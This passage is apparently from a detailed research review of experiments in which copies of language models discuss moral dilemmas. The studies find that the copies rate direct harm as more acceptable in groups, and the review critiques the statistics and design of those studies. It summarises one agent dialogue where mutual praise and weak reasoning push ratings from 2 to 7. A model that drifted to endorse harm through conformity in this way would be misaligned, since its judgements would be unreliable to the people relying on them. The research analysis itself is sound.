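| Closer attention to outcomes | More sensitivity to consequences | Still changed, because members remember the arguments |

The Munich ratings cannot show which part of the judgement changed, because in every story the better outcome required breaking a norm. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared groups and individuals using the CNI model. Groups were more sensitive to consequences (C), but did not differ from individuals in sensitivity to norms (N) or general preference for inaction (I). This implies that groups would reject more pointless harm as well as accept more beneficial harm.

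This result favours the explanation based on outcomes and makes some simpler ones less likely. If groups had merely become more tolerant of every option, they would probably have accepted more acts of all kinds, which would appear in the model as a lower preference for inaction (I). If groups had merely answered less erratically than individuals, their sensitivity to norms should have risen too. But finding no difference in I is weak evidence that there was none, because I is the least reliable of the three measures.

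Groups may be more utilitarian than individuals because they are calmer, and research on individuals gives this explanation some support. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* cites one experiment in which people under stress gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, and another in which a CNI analysis linked stress to stronger sensitivity to norms. If the explanation is right, groups should also be less sensitive to norms, but Rokosz and colleagues did not find that.

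The timing in the Zoom experiment also doesn't fit the stress hypothesis well. Anxiety was lowest in the final private stage, so acceptance should have been highest then, but the average rating had fallen back. Keshmirian acknowledges that this needs further investigation. Anxiety may also have fallen because people had grown used to the task. A group that went through the same three stages without any discussion would have shown whether this was the reason.

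Groups might approve of harm because no single member has to answer for the decision. Keshmirian reviews earlier research which found that people lie more in groups and expect to regret a decision less when they share it. However, the participants in Munich were judging what a fictional character had already done, so they shared responsibility only for their verdict.

Hashimoto and colleagues measured feelings about responsibility with statements such as not wanting to be responsible for victimising one person. Average agreement rose from 4.99 after the first judgement to 5.31 after the discussion, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Students with higher scores were also less willing to pull the lever, while agreement with deontological statements had no consistent effect. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may avoid acting for fear of a bad reputation. But the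 students gave their final answers individually, so there was no joint decision to share the blame for, and neither experiment is a good test of shared responsibility.

In *Feeling socially connected increases utilitarian choices in moral dilemmas*, Lucas and Livingston (2014) reported that people who felt more connected to others made more utilitarian choices in cases where someone directly harms one person to save five. A discussion might create such a feeling even among strangers.

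Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami checked this in the Zoom experiment by asking participants how connected, accepted and lonely they felt. None of these feelings was clearly related to how utilitarian a group was. If anything, the estimate for feeling connected was in the opposite direction, with an interval from −1.88 to 0.11. With only 15 groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship. The team also found no evidence that people endorsed utilitarian decisions to appear competent or leader-like.

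The CNI results best fit the explanation that discussion makes people pay closer attention to outcomes, but that explanation still needs a reason why discussion would do this. More thinking is apparently not enough. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, individuals who considered their reasons before deciding paid more attention to norms, and their sensitivity to consequences did not change. If discussion makes people focus on consequences, the cause is more likely to be something they hear from each other. The effect should then last, at least for a while, which fits Germar's report of changed private judgements better than it fits the first Munich experiment.

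### Which outcomes people care about

People who attend to outcomes do not always favour the greatest total benefit. In *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) asked 322 people to choose how to divide resources among others. An egalitarian option kept the shares similar, a utilitarian option made the total as large as possible, and a "maximin" option gave the poorest person as much as possible. After their first decisions, participants either thought about similar choices alone or discussed them in pairs.

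In two experiments described in a conference abstract, Ueshima and Kameda found that participants became less concerned about inequality after a discussion and preferred the maximin option, which gives the worst-off recipient as much as possible. The researchers analysed the conversations and the information that participants looked up, and linked the shift to concern for that recipient.

These results do not contradict a boost in the footbridge case. Somebody dies whether or not the man is pushed, so the worst-off person fares equally badly either way and the maximin principle does not settle the choice. If killing one person would instead spare many others a serious injury, a utilitarian might accept the killing if enough people would benefit, but someone concerned mainly with the worst-off would reject it. Group discussions of such cases could show whether people become more concerned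 with the total benefit or with the worst-off person.

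## The experiment that put language models into discussion groups

Copies of one language model accept direct harm more readily after discussing a case with each other than when they judge it alone. Keshmirian and colleagues found this in personal dilemmas for all six models they tested, although GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of more than two. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain because a model in the group condition also gets a different instruction, receives a long transcript and writes much more than a model that judges alone.

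### How the discussions ran

The team tested Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and three models from Alibaba: Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the main experiment, all the agents in a group were copies of the same model and differed only in their names, such as "Agent_1". Unlike people in a human group, they didn't have different values and knowledge, so any disagreement at the start came from randomness in how the model generates text.

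The agents take turns, and each contribution ends with a rating. After six rounds, a pair has produced 12 contributions and a triad 18. Each agent then receives the whole transcript once more and gives its private rating.

The prompt for this last step closely matches the solo prompt, which is a strength of the design. Both ask for a "private, detailed argument" and a rating. The main differences are the transcript and the stated goal of a consensus.

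The team collected 51,090 ratings across all its tests, including those on general moral statements and the CNI dilemmas. It discarded 289 of them (0.57%) because 250 were outside the rating scale and 39 were not numbers. Refusals can therefore have had very little influence here, whereas they dominated some of Himmelreich's results. The team rounded another 1,258 ratings that were fractions, such as 3.5, to whole numbers.

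### From ratings to odds

A rating of 6 means more acceptance than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. The team therefore used a cumulative logit model, a statistical method that uses only the order of the ratings.

A seven-point scale has six places to cut it in two, such as between 3 and 4. For each cut, the method compares the chance that a rating Y falls at or below the point k with the chance that it falls above:

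log [P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = κₖ − β × Group − u

The term κₖ reflects how common low ratings are in the solo condition. "Group" is 0 for a solo rating and 1 for a rating from a discussion. The term u allows for differences between dilemmas and between repeated runs of the same dilemma. Dilemmas differ because some acts are easier to accept than others. The term β is the effect of discussion. Because of the minus sign, a positive β makes low ratings less likely and high ratings more likely.

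For personal dilemmas, Keshmirian and colleagues report an effect of β = 0.635 on their conference poster and 0.594 in the July 2025 version of the paper. Raising e to the power β gives the odds ratio. The poster's value gives a ratio of about 1.9, meaning that discussion nearly doubled the odds of a rating at or above any given point on the scale.

Multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises the probability by a smaller factor. If 30% of solo ratings are 4 or higher, for example, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.9 gives 0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81/1.81, or about 45%.

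The method applies the same β at every cut. The table shows what this would do to an invented set of solo ratings with an average of exactly 3:

| Ratings of at least | Solo | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 91% |
| 3 | 55% | 70% |
| 4 | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 6 | 8% | 14% |
| 7 | 2% | 4% |

The average in the group column would be 3.56. With ratings this spread out, the reported effect is a little over half a point on the scale.

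### Where the boost appears

The following table compares group ratings with solo ratings. A β of zero would mean no difference.

| Dilemmas and groups | β, July 2025 | β, poster | Odds ratio, poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Personal, all groups | 0.594 | 0.635 | 1.89 |
| Personal, pairs | 0.712 | 0.736 | 2.09 |
| Personal, triads | 0.572 | 0.554 | 1.74 |
| Impersonal, all groups | not significant | −0.023 | 0.98 |

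The result for the impersonal dilemmas is unlikely to be non-significant simply because the study was too small to detect an effect. The poster's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.88 to 1.09. The top of that range is far below the bottom of the range for personal dilemmas, which is about 1.73.

Across all the dilemmas, the models' odds rose by 36%, close to the human increases of 45% in Munich and 30% on Zoom. However, the human figures come from the groups' joint ratings, not from members' private views afterwards. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami described the human result as normative conformity, meaning that people went along with a verdict they did not necessarily accept.

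The models' ratings were still higher in private, but this doesn't show that discussion convinced them more thoroughly than it convinced people. A person who rates a story again has their own convictions and can ignore what the group said, whereas a model's private prompt includes every argument and rating from the discussion. Without that transcript, the model would have no trace of the discussion and would give its solo rating again, so the private rating can't show whether a change of mind lasts.

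Pairs and triads shifted by similar amounts. In the July 2025 version, the difference between them was 0.14 and not significant (p = 0.27). On the poster, the difference is 0.18 and the standard errors are less than half as large, so a new test might well show that pairs shift more than triads. Neither version provides evidence that adding a third agent increases the effect.

Size may still matter in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a paper by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, covers populations of agents built from one model. According to a summary by the research group NERDS, the number of agents can amplify a bias, create one, or reverse the outcome each agent would choose alone.

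The effects for individual models are the same in the July 2025 version and on the poster. The last column applies each effect to a starting point where 30% of solo ratings are 4 or higher. The 30% is only an illustration, because solo ratings differed between models.

| Model | β | Odds ratio | From 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 49% |
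| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 43% |

The effect for GPT-4.1 was significant in groups of three but not in pairs, and according to a note on the poster, it also held in groups of four. In the abstract of the published paper, Keshmirian and colleagues write that all models rated violations as more acceptable in groups, without mentioning the exception for GPT-4.1 in pairs.

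Five of the six effects are larger than the pooled figure of 0.635, probably because the formula for the pooled analysis has no term for which language model gave a rating. Differences between the language models add to the unexplained spread of the ratings, and in a logit model extra spread makes β smaller. The pooled figure may therefore understate the boost for a typical language model in this set.

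The boost does not extend to every kind of harm for the greater good. The July 2025 version also tests harmful actions and harmful omissions separately. On actions, groups of Qwen3 gave higher ratings than the solo model (1.59), while groups of Qwen2.5 gave lower ones (−1.23). On omissions, groups of Gemma 3 (−1.05) and GPT-4.1 (−1.92) became less accepting. People in Munich, by contrast, had become more accepting in both kinds of story. The figures for QwQ and Qwen3 on actions are identical in every column, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

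### Two agents discuss a parent's choice

The July 2025 version includes a complete discussion between two agents about a wartime dilemma. An enemy doctor intends to perform a deadly experiment on one of a parent's two children, who are eight and five, and lets the parent choose which one. If the parent brings neither child within 24 hours, the doctor will find and experiment on both.

| Turn | Agent | Rating | What the turn adds |
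|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Choosing makes the parent complicit, but it might save one child, and the parent acts under duress |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Coercion removes any real freedom of choice; the parent and the surviving child may suffer lasting trauma |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Agreement about coercion |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | The choice can count as an act of "moral resilience" |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Agreement about resilience, with hope of healing and growth |
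| 6 | 2 | 5 | Nothing new |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | Nothing new |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | The trauma may lead to personal growth, and a 5 may underestimate the complexity of the case |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | Agreement |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | The growth may be collective too, and an even higher rating might be right |
| 11 | 1 | 6 | Confirmation of the 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | Turn 10 again, almost word for word |
| Private | 1 | 7 | The choice is a "tragic necessity", a phrase from turn 2 |
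| Private | 2 | 6 | Coercion and resilience again |

Neither agent ever lowers its rating. The only objection to the act itself, that it makes the parent complicit, comes in the first turn, and neither agent develops it. Neither asks whether a parent may rank two children to whom they owe the same protection, or whether the doctor can be expected to keep his word. Agent 2 mentions trauma as a harm of the choice, but two turns later the same trauma is presented as an opportunity for resilience and used to support a higher rating.

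Some of the agents' arguments are poor. Complexity is a reason to be less certain about a case, but both agents treat it as a reason to find the act more acceptable. Coercion is a better reason, though it may excuse the parent without making the choice right. The rating scale doesn't distinguish an excusable act from an acceptable one.

This dilemma is also a mild test of willingness to sacrifice someone. If the parent refuses, both children die, so the child the parent hands over would have died anyway. The man on the footbridge, by contrast, would live if nobody pushed him. A person who strictly opposes using one life to save others might still forgive the parent, so a high rating here is weak evidence of how the same agents would judge the push.

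From the second turn onwards, nearly every turn begins by praising the other agent or the quality of the exchange. This politeness may have affected the team's analysis of emotions. One automatic classifier labelled 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments as expressing approval. A second classifier found disgust in 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments. Keshmirian and colleagues think the change reflects the utilitarian shift, but some of the "approval" could be of Agent 1 rather than of the parent's decision.

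One conversation can't show what usually happens, but an experiment on a different task also found that simulated groups agree too much. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents in each simulated group started from the human members' answers. When people and agents were scored in comparable ways, the simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human ones, by 34 percentage points for ordinary chat models and 44 for reasoning models. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always did. Agreement among the agents also didn't indicate whether the group had solved the puzzle.

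### A shift towards the middle of the scale

All six models had average solo ratings below 4, the neutral point, in personal dilemmas. A model whose rating rises from 3 to 3.5 rates the harm as less unacceptable than before, but still as unacceptable. Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups endorse direct harm, but this is accurate only for ratings above 4. In the invented example above, the share of such ratings rises from 20% to 32%, so most of the group's ratings still don't endorse the act.

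Because the ratings started low, another possible explanation is that discussion draws all ratings towards the middle of the scale. This would make acts that a model condemns more acceptable to it even if it had not become more utilitarian. It could also explain why ratings for impersonal dilemmas did not change, if the solo ratings for those were already close to 4. Researchers could test this with acts that single models rate at 5 or 6. Discussion should lower those ratings if it pulls them towards the middle, but not if it makes models more utilitarian.

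Some simulated groups move towards the middle. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), language models played the members of discussion groups. To test for polarisation, in which a group moves further in the direction it already favoured, researchers compared each group's agreed position with its members' first ratings. In the basic version of the simulation, the average shift over 24 set-ups was only −0.09 points. When the members started furthest apart, with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the agreed position moved 0.58 points towards the centre.

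A pull towards the middle may explain part of the average boost, but it doesn't explain the discussion about the two children, where the ratings passed 4 on the fourth turn and ended at 6 and 7. Gemma 3's large effect is also hard to explain this way, unless its solo ratings were very low.

### The instruction to agree

A request for consensus should bring ratings closer together, but it gives no obvious reason for the average to rise, especially among copies of one model that start from similar views. The group prompt also contains instructions to make a detailed contribution every time and to adjust one's opinion if the arguments warrant it. An agent in a pair receives these instructions six times. The case against handing over a child is short, and the first speaker has usually stated it already. An agent that has to keep contributing may therefore write more about excuses, context and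 possible benefits, which could raise ratings even though nothing in the prompt favours the utilitarian side.

The team could separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the conversation using ratings it already has. The first speaker gives its opening rating before any other agent has spoken. If these opening ratings are higher than solo ratings, the group prompt makes the model more accepting. If they match, the increase comes from the conversation. In the example, the opening rating was 2, which is at least consistent with the conversation causing the increase.

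Researchers could also remove the word "consensus" and ask the agents only to exchange views, or they could guarantee opposition by assigning positions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent judges a dilemma, three others argue for assigned positions, and the first agent then judges again. This design lets researchers measure how one agent's rating responds to a known balance of arguments, which is impossible when every agent is free to agree.

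Unequal amounts of reasoning create a similar problem. A solo rating follows one argument, while a private rating in a triad follows 18 contributions and a final argument. People given more time can change their minds without hearing from anyone else, and a model might do the same if it wrote 18 arguments by itself. For the published version, Keshmirian and colleagues therefore added a control in which a single model repeatedly criticises and revises its own reasoning.

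### Ratings that are not independent

Two agents that have received the same 12 contributions are likely to give similar private ratings, like the 6 and the 7 in the example. The statistical model has no term for the conversation, so it treats their ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

If only the private ratings entered the analysis, the problem could make the standard error too small by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. This would happen if all three agents in a triad always gave the same rating, so that each conversation provided one piece of evidence instead of three. Correcting for this worst case would reduce the z-value (the effect divided by its standard error) for personal dilemmas from 14.3 to about 8.3, still far above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. GPT-4.1's z-value would drop from 3.35 to 1.9, just below the threshold.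 The effects for the other five models would remain significant.

The statistical model does allow ratings of a dilemma to drift from one repetition to the next, which is odd because the repetitions are separate runs and their order should not matter. Yet adding this drift improved the fit considerably. This may be because agents in the same conversation share a repetition number, in which case the drift would capture some of the dependence between them.

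The formula also makes an assumption that could matter more. It lets dilemmas differ in how acceptable they are, but assumes that discussion has the same effect on all of them. If most of the boost came from a few dilemmas with unusual features, such as a victim who will die anyway, the analysis would not show it. The reported p-values then apply to this set of dilemmas and are weaker evidence about new ones. Letting β vary between dilemmas would show how widely the boost extends.

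### What the human raters checked

A model could raise its rating without changing its argument, so the team checked whether the arguments matched the ratings. An ethics expert assessed a small sample of arguments, and a language model assessed a larger one. Both found the arguments coherent and in line with the ratings.

The team also recruited 112 Americans online. Each person read four dilemmas, each with an argument that a model had written, and gave the argument two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how much it supported a utilitarian approach and one for how much it supported a deontological approach. Two people rated each argument in the sample, which covered about 1% of the arguments in the analysis.

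The models' acceptability ratings correlated at 0.58 with the average utilitarian rating from the human readers. The correlation was 0.53 for personal dilemmas (only 42 arguments) and 0.70 for impersonal ones (only 29). It was negative (−0.39) for statements about instrumental harm, but there were just six arguments, too few to conclude much from.

On the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues describe 0.58 as "moderately strong alignment with human moral intuitions". This goes too far, because the readers judged what kind of argument they were reading and did not say what they thought of the dilemmas. A reader who finds an act appalling can still recognise that an argument for it is utilitarian.

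The check provides reasonable evidence that a high rating usually comes with a utilitarian argument, and that the ratings are not arbitrary. Some of the mismatch may be due to the readers, since only two assessed each argument and they may have disagreed. But the correlation doesn't show why ratings rise in groups, because it would be just as high if the consensus instruction, the extra writing or a pull towards the middle of the scale had changed both the arguments and the ratings.

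### Related experiments by other teams

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on personal dilemmas. Two other teams have run similar discussions on different moral questions, and their results only partly agree with the original findings.

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) reports the closer of the two experiments. Over four rounds, six copies of one model discussed the 90 statements about instrumental harm and impartial beneficence from the Greatest Good Benchmark. The researchers repeated each discussion 12 times, with a new group each time, and tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

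Erisken and colleagues removed one of the doubts about the work by Keshmirian and colleagues by telling the single models, too, that they were part of a group. The difference between the conditions therefore came mainly from the interaction. For most models, the researchers could not reliably predict the group's ratings from the single model's. Groups often moved towards the ends of the scale, as if the agents had reinforced one another's positions.

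This counts against a general pull towards the middle, but it isn't a utilitarian boost either. Single models mostly rejected instrumental harm, so if their groups moved further in the same direction, discussion made them less willing to harm some people for the greater good. Discussion may affect judgments of general statements and stories differently, because a statement about torture contains no coerced parent whom the agents could gradually excuse.

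Erisken and colleagues also reversed the meaning of each statement together with the rating scale, so that a given number still stood for the same attitude. Most single models' scores for instrumental harm changed a great deal, sometimes crossing the neutral point, and groups were similarly sensitive to the reversal. Keshmirian and colleagues kept the scenario wording and the scale the same in both conditions, which protects their comparison from many wording effects, but they did not test whether the boost would still appear if models rated how *unacceptable* the act is. If agents in a discussion tend to drift towards higher numbers whatever the numbers mean, groups would look more deontological on that question.

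In the other study, *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models judge 1,000 cases in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The models first voted separately. If they disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds. By the end, they were unanimous in 94.7% of cases.

The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured the larger group, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always saves more lives). The preference became stronger in all five models. Llama 3.3 changed most, from 0.39 to 0.91, while Grok 4 Fast barely changed from 0.92. At first this seems to conflict with the finding that impersonal dilemmas showed no boost, because the car cases are much more like the switch case than the footbridge case.

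The groups in this study, however, combined models with different views, and most of the change came from minorities joining majorities. Even without debate, majority voting can make a group's choices more consistent than those of its members. The five models' first votes favoured the larger group about 86% of the time. If five voters each favoured it at that rate independently, their majority would favour it about 98% of the time. Todorov and colleagues call the result extremisation and found it for other preferences, such as saving humans over animals. Copies of a single model that rate acts from 1 to 7 have no such built-in majority, so the rise in their ratings in personal dilemmas still needs a separate explanation.

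## Which parts of the judgement change in groups

Agents may rate a harmful but beneficial act higher in a group because they give more weight to outcomes, give less weight to the rule against harming, count everyone's welfare more equally, or are readier to approve of acting. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that human groups become more sensitive to consequences, whereas some language models become less sensitive to norms, others more impartial, and others biased towards action.

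These changes are not equally worrying. The July 2025 version of the paper points out that impartiality is a feature of legal systems, whereas those systems would treat a general tendency to break norms as a risk. But its figures do not clearly show which change occurred, because several contradict the text describing them.

### Impartiality or tolerance of harm

The models rated statements from the two parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale alone and after discussion. The table below gives the effects from the July 2025 version, on the same log-odds scale as the main results. That version labels them "Group vs. Solo", so a positive number would normally mean an increase in groups.

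| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 (not significant) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 (not significant) | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.43 (not significant) |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

On this reading, discussion made no model significantly more impartial and made three of them less so. Agreement with instrumental harm rose in every model except Qwen3. But the accompanying text reports a highly significant increase in impartial beneficence across all the models together, which is hard to reconcile with a decrease in five models and a tiny increase in one.

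Either of two errors would explain the contradiction. The numbers could be solo minus group, which would reverse every sign, or the two column headings could be swapped. In both cases, impartial beneficence would have risen significantly in at least three models, and agreement with instrumental harm would have fallen in at least three.

There are signs of a reversal elsewhere. One chart in the appendix has "Group → Solo" in its title, although its caption treats positive values as increases in groups. The poster also describes GPT-4.1 as more "beneficence-oriented" in groups, the opposite of what −1.15 would mean. But the table as labelled fits the main experiment better, because models that accept more direct harm after a discussion should also agree more with statements in favour of instrumental harm. The fit is loose, though, since Qwen3 had the second-largest boost in personal dilemmas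 and no significant change on instrumental harm.

Llama 3.3's effect on impartial beneficence is also large enough to need checking. An effect of 5.36 changes the odds of a rating above a given point on the scale by a factor of more than 200, so if 90% of the model's solo ratings were above that point, only 4% of its group ratings would be.

The direction of these changes also affects how to explain the boost in personal dilemmas. Most of the models that Marraffini and colleagues tested endorsed impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. If these six models start from the same position, the table as labelled shows both attitudes moving towards the middle of the scale, and the boost might be part of that general shift. If the signs are reversed, both attitudes move towards the ends, as Erisken and colleagues often found in their groups. The boost would then be harder to explain,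 because groups would accept more harm in stories while rejecting it more firmly in principle.

In the abstract of the published NeurIPS paper, Keshmirian and colleagues still give "enhanced impartiality" as an example of what changed, but they don't name the models concerned, so the direction of the change remains unclear. The average solo and group ratings for each model and subscale would settle it.

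### Four types of dilemma

The CNI dilemmas vary the norm and the consequences separately, so they should separate the effects of rules and outcomes more clearly than general statements do. Across all six models, ratings rose significantly in groups for only one of the four dilemma types, in which a norm requires the act and the act does more good than harm. The effect was 0.33, an odds ratio of about 1.4. The July 2025 version interprets this as greater sensitivity to consequences (C), with no change in sensitivity to norms (N) or in the preference for inaction (I).

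A rise in C should appear mainly in dilemmas where the outcome and the norm conflict, but the groups showed no significant change on those dilemmas. In the earlier worked example, a higher C raises acceptance of forbidden but beneficial acts by 15 percentage points, and of required and beneficial acts by only five.

If ratings behaved like probabilities of acting, no values of C, N and I in the CNI model could produce this result. In the model's equations, the gap in acceptance between beneficial and costly acts equals C for both forbidden and required acts. But when acceptance rises only for acts that are both required and beneficial, the gap grows among required acts and stays the same among forbidden ones.

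The simpler scores that Liu and Liao proposed, which compare average acceptance rates, don't isolate sensitivity to consequences either. If acceptance rises only for acts that are both required and beneficial, the gap between beneficial and costly acts widens by exactly as much as the gap between required and forbidden acts. The finding is therefore as much evidence of greater sensitivity to norms as to consequences.

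Ratings of the other three types may also have changed without reaching significance. The p-value for the significant result, 0.045, matches a correction for all 28 possible comparisons among the eight combinations of dilemma type and condition, but only four of these compare solo and group ratings of the same type. To be significant, a z-value has to exceed about 3.03 when correcting for 28 comparisons, but only about 2.50 when correcting for four.

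The results for individual models have inconsistent signs. The July 2025 version describes all of the following effects as utilitarian shifts in groups:

| Model | Type of dilemma | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Required, benefits greater | −0.363 |
| GPT-4.1 | Forbidden, benefits greater | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.3 | Forbidden, benefits greater, and forbidden, costs greater | −0.868 |

If a positive number means higher ratings in groups, GPT-4.1 became more accepting of beneficial acts, while QwQ and Llama 3.3 became less accepting. The reverse is true if a negative number means higher ratings, so at least one of the three descriptions is wrong either way.

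The paper also describes Llama 3.3's results inconsistently. It states that the model's groups favoured interventions that maximise welfare in both types it lists, but by its own definitions, acting in one of those types does more harm than good. It then describes the groups' preference for decisions with the worst outcomes as surprising, but places these decisions among the required acts with greater benefits, where acting has the best outcome.

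Swapping those two labels would make the account consistent. Llama 3.3's groups would then have become more accepting of beneficial acts, whether or not a norm forbade them, and of acts that were both forbidden and harmful overall. There is no evidence that the same mix-up affected the pooled analysis, but if it did, the one significant increase there would concern forbidden acts that do more harm than good, and the conclusion about consequences would no longer hold. Alternatively, the "decision" the models rated may sometimes have been a decision not to act, in which case a higher rating would mean less acceptance of the act.

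### The contrast with people

The claim that models differ from people rests on results from two different methods. Rokosz and colleagues estimated the parameters C, N and I for human groups, while the results for models come from comparing their ratings, without estimating those parameters. The two methods could lead to different conclusions from the same answers, so a difference between people and models may be partly a difference in method.

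The comparison is also between an average over many human groups and six individual language models. Individual human groups may differ from each other as much as the models do. The closest counterpart to the human average is the pooled result for all the models, which the July 2025 version describes as mirroring the human pattern.

The evidence for differences between the models varies in strength. Llama 3.3's effect is too large to be due to chance, but the p-values for QwQ and GPT-4.1 are 0.0395 and 0.0492. Six models and four types of dilemma make 24 comparisons, and without a correction, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. To show that two models differ, researchers also have to test the difference between them directly, because a significant effect in one but not the other isn't enough.

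### Fitted parameters for pairs of agents

Wu and Deng fitted the CNI model to yes-or-no choices, which avoided the problem with ratings. They tested both single agents and pairs. In the parallel condition, two agents decided separately and then saw each other's decision. In the collaborative condition, agents that disagreed judged the dilemma again until they agreed. Each table cell gives C, N and I, in that order.

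| Condition | Qwen-1.5-14B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, unobserved | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0.05, 0.61, 0.82 | 0, 0.21, 0.21 |
| Alone, observed | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0.02, 0.55, 0.83 | 0.11, 0.23, 0.11 |
| Pair, parallel | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0.02, 0.55, 0.83 | 0.02, 0.30, 0.11 |
| Pair, collaborative | 0, 0.21, 0.95 | 0.11, 0.51, 0.83 | 0.11, 0.32, 0.12 |

Compared with parallel decisions, collaboration significantly reduced Qwen's sensitivity to norms and its preference for inaction. It did not significantly change any parameter in the other two models.

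Qwen's N fell mainly because its pairs accepted fewer of the acts that a norm required, rather than because they were more willing to harm people. Qwen accepted half of the required acts when alone and unobserved, and a quarter in collaboration. Its pairs also accepted about 8% of the forbidden acts that would have done more harm than good, the equivalent of one story, but they still rejected every forbidden act that would have done more good than harm. Qwen therefore became less sensitive to norms without any utilitarian boost.

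More than half of this fall in N occurred without a second agent. Telling Qwen that others would observe its decisions lowered N from 0.50 to 0.33, and having it decide in parallel with another agent did not lower N further. The effect of mentioning other people in a prompt is easy to mistake for an effect of discussion.

The other two models showed no clear boost either. Llama3-8B accepted 9% of forbidden but beneficial acts alone and 17% in collaboration, a difference of about one story. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 67% of these acts both alone and in collaboration, but its acceptance of forbidden acts whose costs exceeded their benefits was 63% in parallel and 51% in collaboration. This pattern was the closest to the human one and would suggest greater sensitivity to consequences, but the rise in C, which measures that sensitivity, was not significant.

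These results do not disprove the boost that Keshmirian and colleagues found, because Wu and Deng used other models, other dilemmas and a different procedure for reaching agreement. Some of Wu and Deng's confidence intervals are wrong. For Qwen judging alone and unobserved, the estimate for N is 0.50, but its interval runs from 0.87 to 1.13. The intervals for N and I are apparently swapped.

### Readiness to act

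The dilemmas based on historical events produced a much larger effect than the personal dilemmas. The July 2025 version reports a value of 2.12, which means the odds of a higher rating were about eight times as high. The reported z-value (9.23) does not match the standard error (0.29), since 2.12 divided by 0.29 is 7.3, but chance could not plausibly explain an effect with either z-value.

Ratings rose both for killing and for lesser harms. Some of the historical decisions, such as buying the stolen financial records, involve no direct violence. The statement on the poster that groups showed no boost in "more abstract or indirect-harm scenarios" is true of the impersonal dilemmas, but apparently not of every case without direct harm.

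Groups may simply have become more willing to approve of acting, since the better outcome seems to require an action in the historical cases analysed. The separate set of harmful actions and omissions can test this. If groups give more weight to outcomes, they should rate both higher, whereas if they are more willing to approve of acting, they should rate harmful actions higher relative to harmful omissions. The last column below therefore subtracts the effect on omissions from the effect on actions.

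| Model | Actions | Omissions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −1.92 | 1.68 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.45 | −1.05 | 1.50 |
| QwQ | 1.59 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 | 1.59 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.23 | 0.85 | −2.08 |

In groups, four of the six models moved towards action, Qwen2.5 moved towards inaction, and Llama 3.3 did not move. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 moved mainly because they judged harmful omissions more harshly, which is the opposite of a utilitarian boost. Only Qwen3 came close to the pattern expected from more weight on outcomes, with a clear rise for actions and a borderline one for omissions (p = 0.05).

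The result for QwQ is doubtful because of the possible copying error in its figures for actions. The text also reports a significant boost on omissions for "Qwen3.5", which is not one of the six models. The value of 0.85 suggests that this should be Qwen2.5.

### One model, several descriptions

The short descriptions of how each model changes in groups differ between the July 2025 version and the later poster:

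| Model | July 2025 | Poster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Breaks rules when the gain is high | More focused on outcomes and more impartial |
| Llama 3.3 | Maximises welfare, largely regardless of norms | Maximises welfare, even when this breaks norms |
| QwQ | Weighs costs and benefits, whatever the norm | Readier to endorse acting when it brings the most benefit |
| Qwen3 | Generally willing to break norms | Same as QwQ |
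| Gemma 3 | – | Utilitarian only within moral norms |
| Qwen2.5 | – | Largely unaffected outside personal dilemmas |

The description of Gemma 3 conflicts with the main experiment. In personal dilemmas, where the act does break a norm, Gemma 3 had the largest boost of all. Keshmirian and colleagues introduce these descriptions as differences in "CNI profiles", so this one may apply only to the CNI dilemmas. The description of Qwen2.5 is also doubtful, because the July 2025 version reports significant effects on Qwen2.5's ratings of instrumental harm, harmful actions and harmful omissions.

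### The language of the arguments

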